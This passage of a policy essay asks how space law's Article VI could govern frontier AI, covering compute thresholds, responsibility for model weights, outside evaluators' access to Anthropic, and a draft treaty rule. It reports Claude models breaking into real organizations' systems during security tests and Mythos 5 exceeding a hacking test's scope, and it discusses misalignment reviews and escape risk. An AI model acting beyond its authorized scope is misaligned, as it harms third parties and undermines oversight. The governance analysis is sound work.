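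The Act requires no licence before release, so in Article VI's terms it provides supervision without authorization, roughly the reverse of what happened to GPT-5.6. The regulator acts for the people who use the model, not for the country that hosts the developer. This avoids the problem Iran had with Starlink, where the state with power over the company approved of its actions.

Europe's powers, however, apply only to its own market and have gaps even there. The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were not due to start until August 2026. When it wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model that spring, it had to reach an agreement with the company, which it confirmed the day before Trump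 signed the executive order, PPC Land reported. The Commission also cannot make a developer keep a model available, so it had no power under the Act to restore Fable 5 when the US directive took it away from European customers eleven days later.

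## Where the space rule fails for frontier AI developers

The imagined treaty in the Chilean blackout example simply replaces "outer space" in Article VI with "frontier AI". To apply it, a government would need to know when a company begins the activity that requires a licence, which state is responsible for that activity, and whether a particular model contributed to the harm. Under space law, governments can usually settle these points because a satellite is a physical object that somebody has to launch. They are harder to settle for an AI model because it is a file.

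### A launch is hard to hide

A rocket needs a launch pad and cleared airspace, and other countries can watch it fly. Regulators can refuse a licence before the launch. When Swarm ignored a refusal, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found out and fined the company.

Computers train a model by doing arithmetic for weeks or months. A large data centre is as easy to see as a launch pad, but an outsider can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company can then use the finished model internally for as long as it likes. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a chart that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report.

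Models can also do harm before their release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not discover the incident until August. A licence required only for release would not address such accidents.

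The best reply is that governments regulate many things they cannot see. They tax private income by making people declare it and auditing some of the declarations. Governments could similarly require developers to declare a training run before starting it, and again before their staff begin using the model. The law would then have to specify which training runs developers must declare.

### Computing power as the trigger

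Article VI applies to Swarm's ten-centimetre satellites as fully as to a space station. Space law can work without a minimum size because few people launch anything, which keeps the paperwork manageable. Many more people train AI models, including students who train small ones on laptops, so an AI rule needs a minimum size that excludes nearly all training.

Most proposals do this by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. Scholefield and colleagues explain that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and that computing power is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain, so officials can detect, measure and withhold it. The highest level in their review is 100,000 times the lowest, which comes from a treaty that Miotti and Wasil proposed. The table applies some of these levels to two imaginary models.

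| Rule or proposal | Threshold, in operations | Model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ | Model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | Covered | Covered |
| International AI Organization | 10²⁴ | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered |
| President Biden's order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered |
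| California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed | 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered |

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with considerably fewer. These counts include the later stages of training as well as the first. Biden's threshold would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models.

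In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous forum user called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because developers with fewer, unmonitored chips might soon be able to train something dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" still allows for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov's example supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods need about a third as many, so developers could train an equally capable model with 10²⁶. These figures are guesses, since Anthropic has not published totals for individual models. But if they are roughly right, a threshold of 2 × 10²⁶ would have covered Fable 5 but not an equally capable model trained a year later.

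Kaplan's disclosure is stronger evidence against a threshold of 10²⁶ than against thresholds in general. A limit of 10²⁴ would probably have covered every Claude model near the frontier, but it would also have covered many weaker models from other companies. Any fixed number will become outdated as methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who would revise the number as often as every couple of months. States have not amended Article VI since 1967, so the treaty would have to leave the number to a technical body that could change it quickly.

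Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure in November 2026. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss is closer to what a regulator cares about, because it measures what the training achieved. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone could miss a model that became dangerous at that stage. A regulator would also need the developer's cooperation to measure loss.

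A third possibility is to audit everything a company's chips do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each developer log every job, its chip time and its purpose. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

That is impressive, but 6% of a big company's computing power is a lot. If a developer had the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, 6% would be 60,000 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 60,000 of them would complete 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. The audit could show that a company had cut its research overall, but it could not rule out that the company had trained one more frontier model.

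### Who answers for a file?

A satellite has a launching state and a register entry that link it to a government, but an AI model's weights have no equivalent. An American company might train a model in Texas, a customer in Singapore might retrain it, and someone in Brazil might run the result on rented computers in Ireland. A register could hold a digital fingerprint of the original file, but changing a single number in the weights would change the fingerprint.

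One solution is to borrow the idea of the launching state. The state where a company trained a model would be permanently responsible for it, whoever ran the copies. This is clear but harsh, because a developer cannot recall a file that people have downloaded, whereas a satellite's operator can usually still send it commands. The rule suits closed models much better. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers in an evening, far faster than any operator could remove a satellite from orbit.

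Only a small group of countries can launch a satellite, but anyone with enough computing power can run an open model such as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and open models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi was the best open model, with a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Both figures leave out private models, so the gap to the frontier may be wider. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months in September.

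A licensing treaty limited to the most capable closed models might therefore delay misuse by only a few months. That delay could still be valuable, because software makers could use it to repair flaws that a new model had found. The publishers of the strongest open models are well-known companies, so a state could require authorization before they released the weights. But the state could not supervise every copy after release, so it would have to forbid publication of the most capable models or accept that continuing supervision ends when the weights go online. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

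### Tracing the harm

Harm involving an AI model can be harder to trace to its source than harm from a satellite. Search teams recovered pieces of Cosmos 954 after it fell on Canada, but a hacker who uses an AI model leaves no piece of it in the hacked network.

The developer's logs can fill this gap if the model ran on systems whose activity the developer records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found three of the four break-ins. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious. So a developer can trace its models' actions at this scale, though Anthropic was investigating itself, partly with its own model. If criminals run downloaded weights on their own computers, the developer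 has no logs to search.

Several states may also have contributed to the harm. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The ordinary rules attribute the institute's conduct to Britain because the institute is a government body. An AI version of Article VI could also make the United States responsible for Anthropic's part.

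An AI treaty could deal with this overlap by copying the rule that lets a victim of falling debris claim full compensation from any launching state. But it would be harder to establish that a particular AI system caused the damage than that a particular space object did.

### What outside reviewers could see at Anthropic

Even if governments could recognize a frontier model and agree on who was responsible for it, they would still have to supervise its developer. The best evidence on whether anyone can do this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviewed Anthropic repeatedly in 2026.

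In June, before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tests to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. A licensing authority with only the test results would not have known the limit of the model's abilities.

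The October review concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. That reason offers little reassurance about the next models.

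METR had much better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

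Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

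Even so, the reviewers got important information that the public did not. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR read both, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The FCC's licences did not require anyone to find out this much about SpaceX's decisions on service in Ukraine.

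METR had no power to act on what it found. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also objects to the social ties between METR's staff and people at AI companies. In September Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to admit evaluators from several organizations, which would make it less dependent on METR's judgment but would not give any of them legal powers.

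A statute could supply the powers and the access but not reliable methods, which Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers the bigger gap. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies can also be wrong about their own safeguards. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safety classifiers, which filter dangerous requests. A supervisor who read only the company's records would probably have missed the gap too.

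Supervision is still worth attempting, even though these problems make mistakes likely. Regulators can't predict every side effect of a medicine, so they rely on trials before licensing it and reports from doctors afterwards. AI supervision could work similarly if the supervisor could test unreleased models and demand incident reports. A foreign government would still have to trust the home state's supervisor, unless the treaty let that government see the evidence that Anthropic kept from METR's readers.

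### Problems that AI did not create

Some of Article VI's weaknesses would carry over to a similar treaty for any industry. Starlink's licences did not cover SpaceX's choice of customers, and an AI regulator could likewise test every model thoroughly and never ask why a company had cut off a foreign hospital. The drafters could prevent this by writing the treaty to cover decisions about service explicitly.

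They could do much less about a government's dependence on the company it supervises. The United States can replace Anthropic more easily than SpaceX, but if one AI developer pulled far ahead of the others, the government might become just as reluctant to confront it. SpaceX now also develops AI through xAI, the maker of Grok, which won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. An official who wanted to discipline xAI would be dealing with the company that launches many of the Pentagon's satellites.

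### A draft rule and three tests

An article for AI that tried to avoid these problems might read:

> The conduct of a company that develops frontier AI on a state's territory counts as that state's conduct under this treaty, including decisions to restrict or withdraw a service. The state must authorize the company before it trains a model above the agreed computing threshold, uses the model internally, releases it or publishes its weights. The state must supervise the company for as long as the company controls the model, and must have access to the company's records and unreleased models. If another state's armed forces or public services rely on a model, the home state must ensure that they receive 30 days' notice of any withdrawal, with reasons. If an emergency prevents notice, they must receive the reasons within three days. The home state must pay for serious damage abroad to which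 the model substantially contributed, even if somebody stole or copied the model.

The first sentence adopts the traditional reading of Article VI to prevent further dispute over it. The fourth sentence creates the specific obligation that Ukraine could not find in the Outer Space Treaty.

**A developer refuses an ally's military.** An American company supplies Poland's army with a model that plans deliveries. Poland asks to use it to choose targets too, and the company refuses. Under the space rule, the refusal would count as an act of the United States but would breach nothing, because Poland was asking for a new service, as Ukraine was when it asked for Starlink coverage near Crimea. If the company also cut off the delivery planning that night, the United States would be in breach even if no official had known. Poland would not have to prove whether the company or the White House made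 the decision.

After 30 days, though, the company could leave. A duty to keep supplying the model would protect Poland better, but it could force a developer to support uses for which it thinks the model is too unreliable. Unreliability was one of Amodei's objections to autonomous weapons. A notice period is a reasonable compromise in peacetime, but during an invasion a month may be too short to move an army to another system.

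**A government withdraws a model from foreign users.** When the United States made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, the order was already the government's own act, so the draft's first sentence would have added nothing. The duty to give reasons would have helped more, because it would have required the United States to explain the danger by 15 June to any country whose public services relied on the model.

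The United States might have replied with one vague sentence about national security. Other states could object that this was not a reason, but they could not force it to say more unless the treaty gave a court jurisdiction, which Washington would probably refuse to accept. The draft would not protect private businesses abroad, because it covers only armed forces and public services.

**Criminals misuse copied weights abroad.** Thieves copy a model from a company in California, and a gang in another country uses it to shut down hospitals in Kenya. The United States must still supervise the company's security, but no supervisor can control the stolen copy. Under the last sentence, the United States must compensate Kenya if Kenya can show that the model contributed substantially to the attack.

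Kenya might manage that if police seized the gang's server and found the file. Otherwise the United States could say that the gang had probably used an open model, which would be plausible because Kimi, an open model, is about three months behind the best closed ones. Under the draft, Kenya would not have to prove that American officials were careless, but it could still lose if it couldn't show which model the gang used.

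If the company had published the weights deliberately, the state that authorized publication would be liable for misuse indefinitely. Few governments would take that risk, so the rule could amount to a ban on strong open models. It would not affect the small models that Mozilla praises, such as one that diagnoses cassava diseases offline on a farmer's phone, because they are far below any likely threshold. But it would hurt businesses that use large open models as a cheaper alternative to closed ones. China, where the leading open models come from, would have little reason to accept the rule.

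The draft works best in the situation most like Ukraine's with Starlink, where the developer keeps control of the model and another government relies on it.

### When the AI is in orbit

Article VI already applies to computers in space. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip normally found in AI data centres. On 30 January 2026, three days before announcing its acquisition of xAI, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres in orbit.

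*Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) examines AI that helps fly spacecraft. Li worries that a state could escape liability for a collision by arguing that the AI had acted on its own, so the state had breached no standard of care. Conversely, a state might have to pay for damage caused by a foreign company's AI just because the satellite was launched from its territory. Li proposes standards of care for AI systems and a broader definition of the launching state.

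The first worry does not apply to damage on the ground, where the launching state is liable even without fault. For damage in orbit, a claimant could still ask whether people had been careless in letting the AI steer. The second worry applies to any foreign satellite, with or without AI.

If SpaceX ran Grok in data centres on its satellites, the computing would be an activity in outer space, and the United States would have to authorize and supervise it. Under the traditional reading, a decision to stop serving a customer from those satellites would also count as an act of the United States. But if the FCC licensed the satellites as it licensed Starlink, it would not examine the model.

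SpaceX could also train a model in orbit and send the weights down to Earth. Under Nasu's argument about satellite data, space law would not govern how people on the ground used the weights. The United States would be responsible under the treaty for Grok while it ran on a satellite, but not for an identical copy in a data centre in Memphis.
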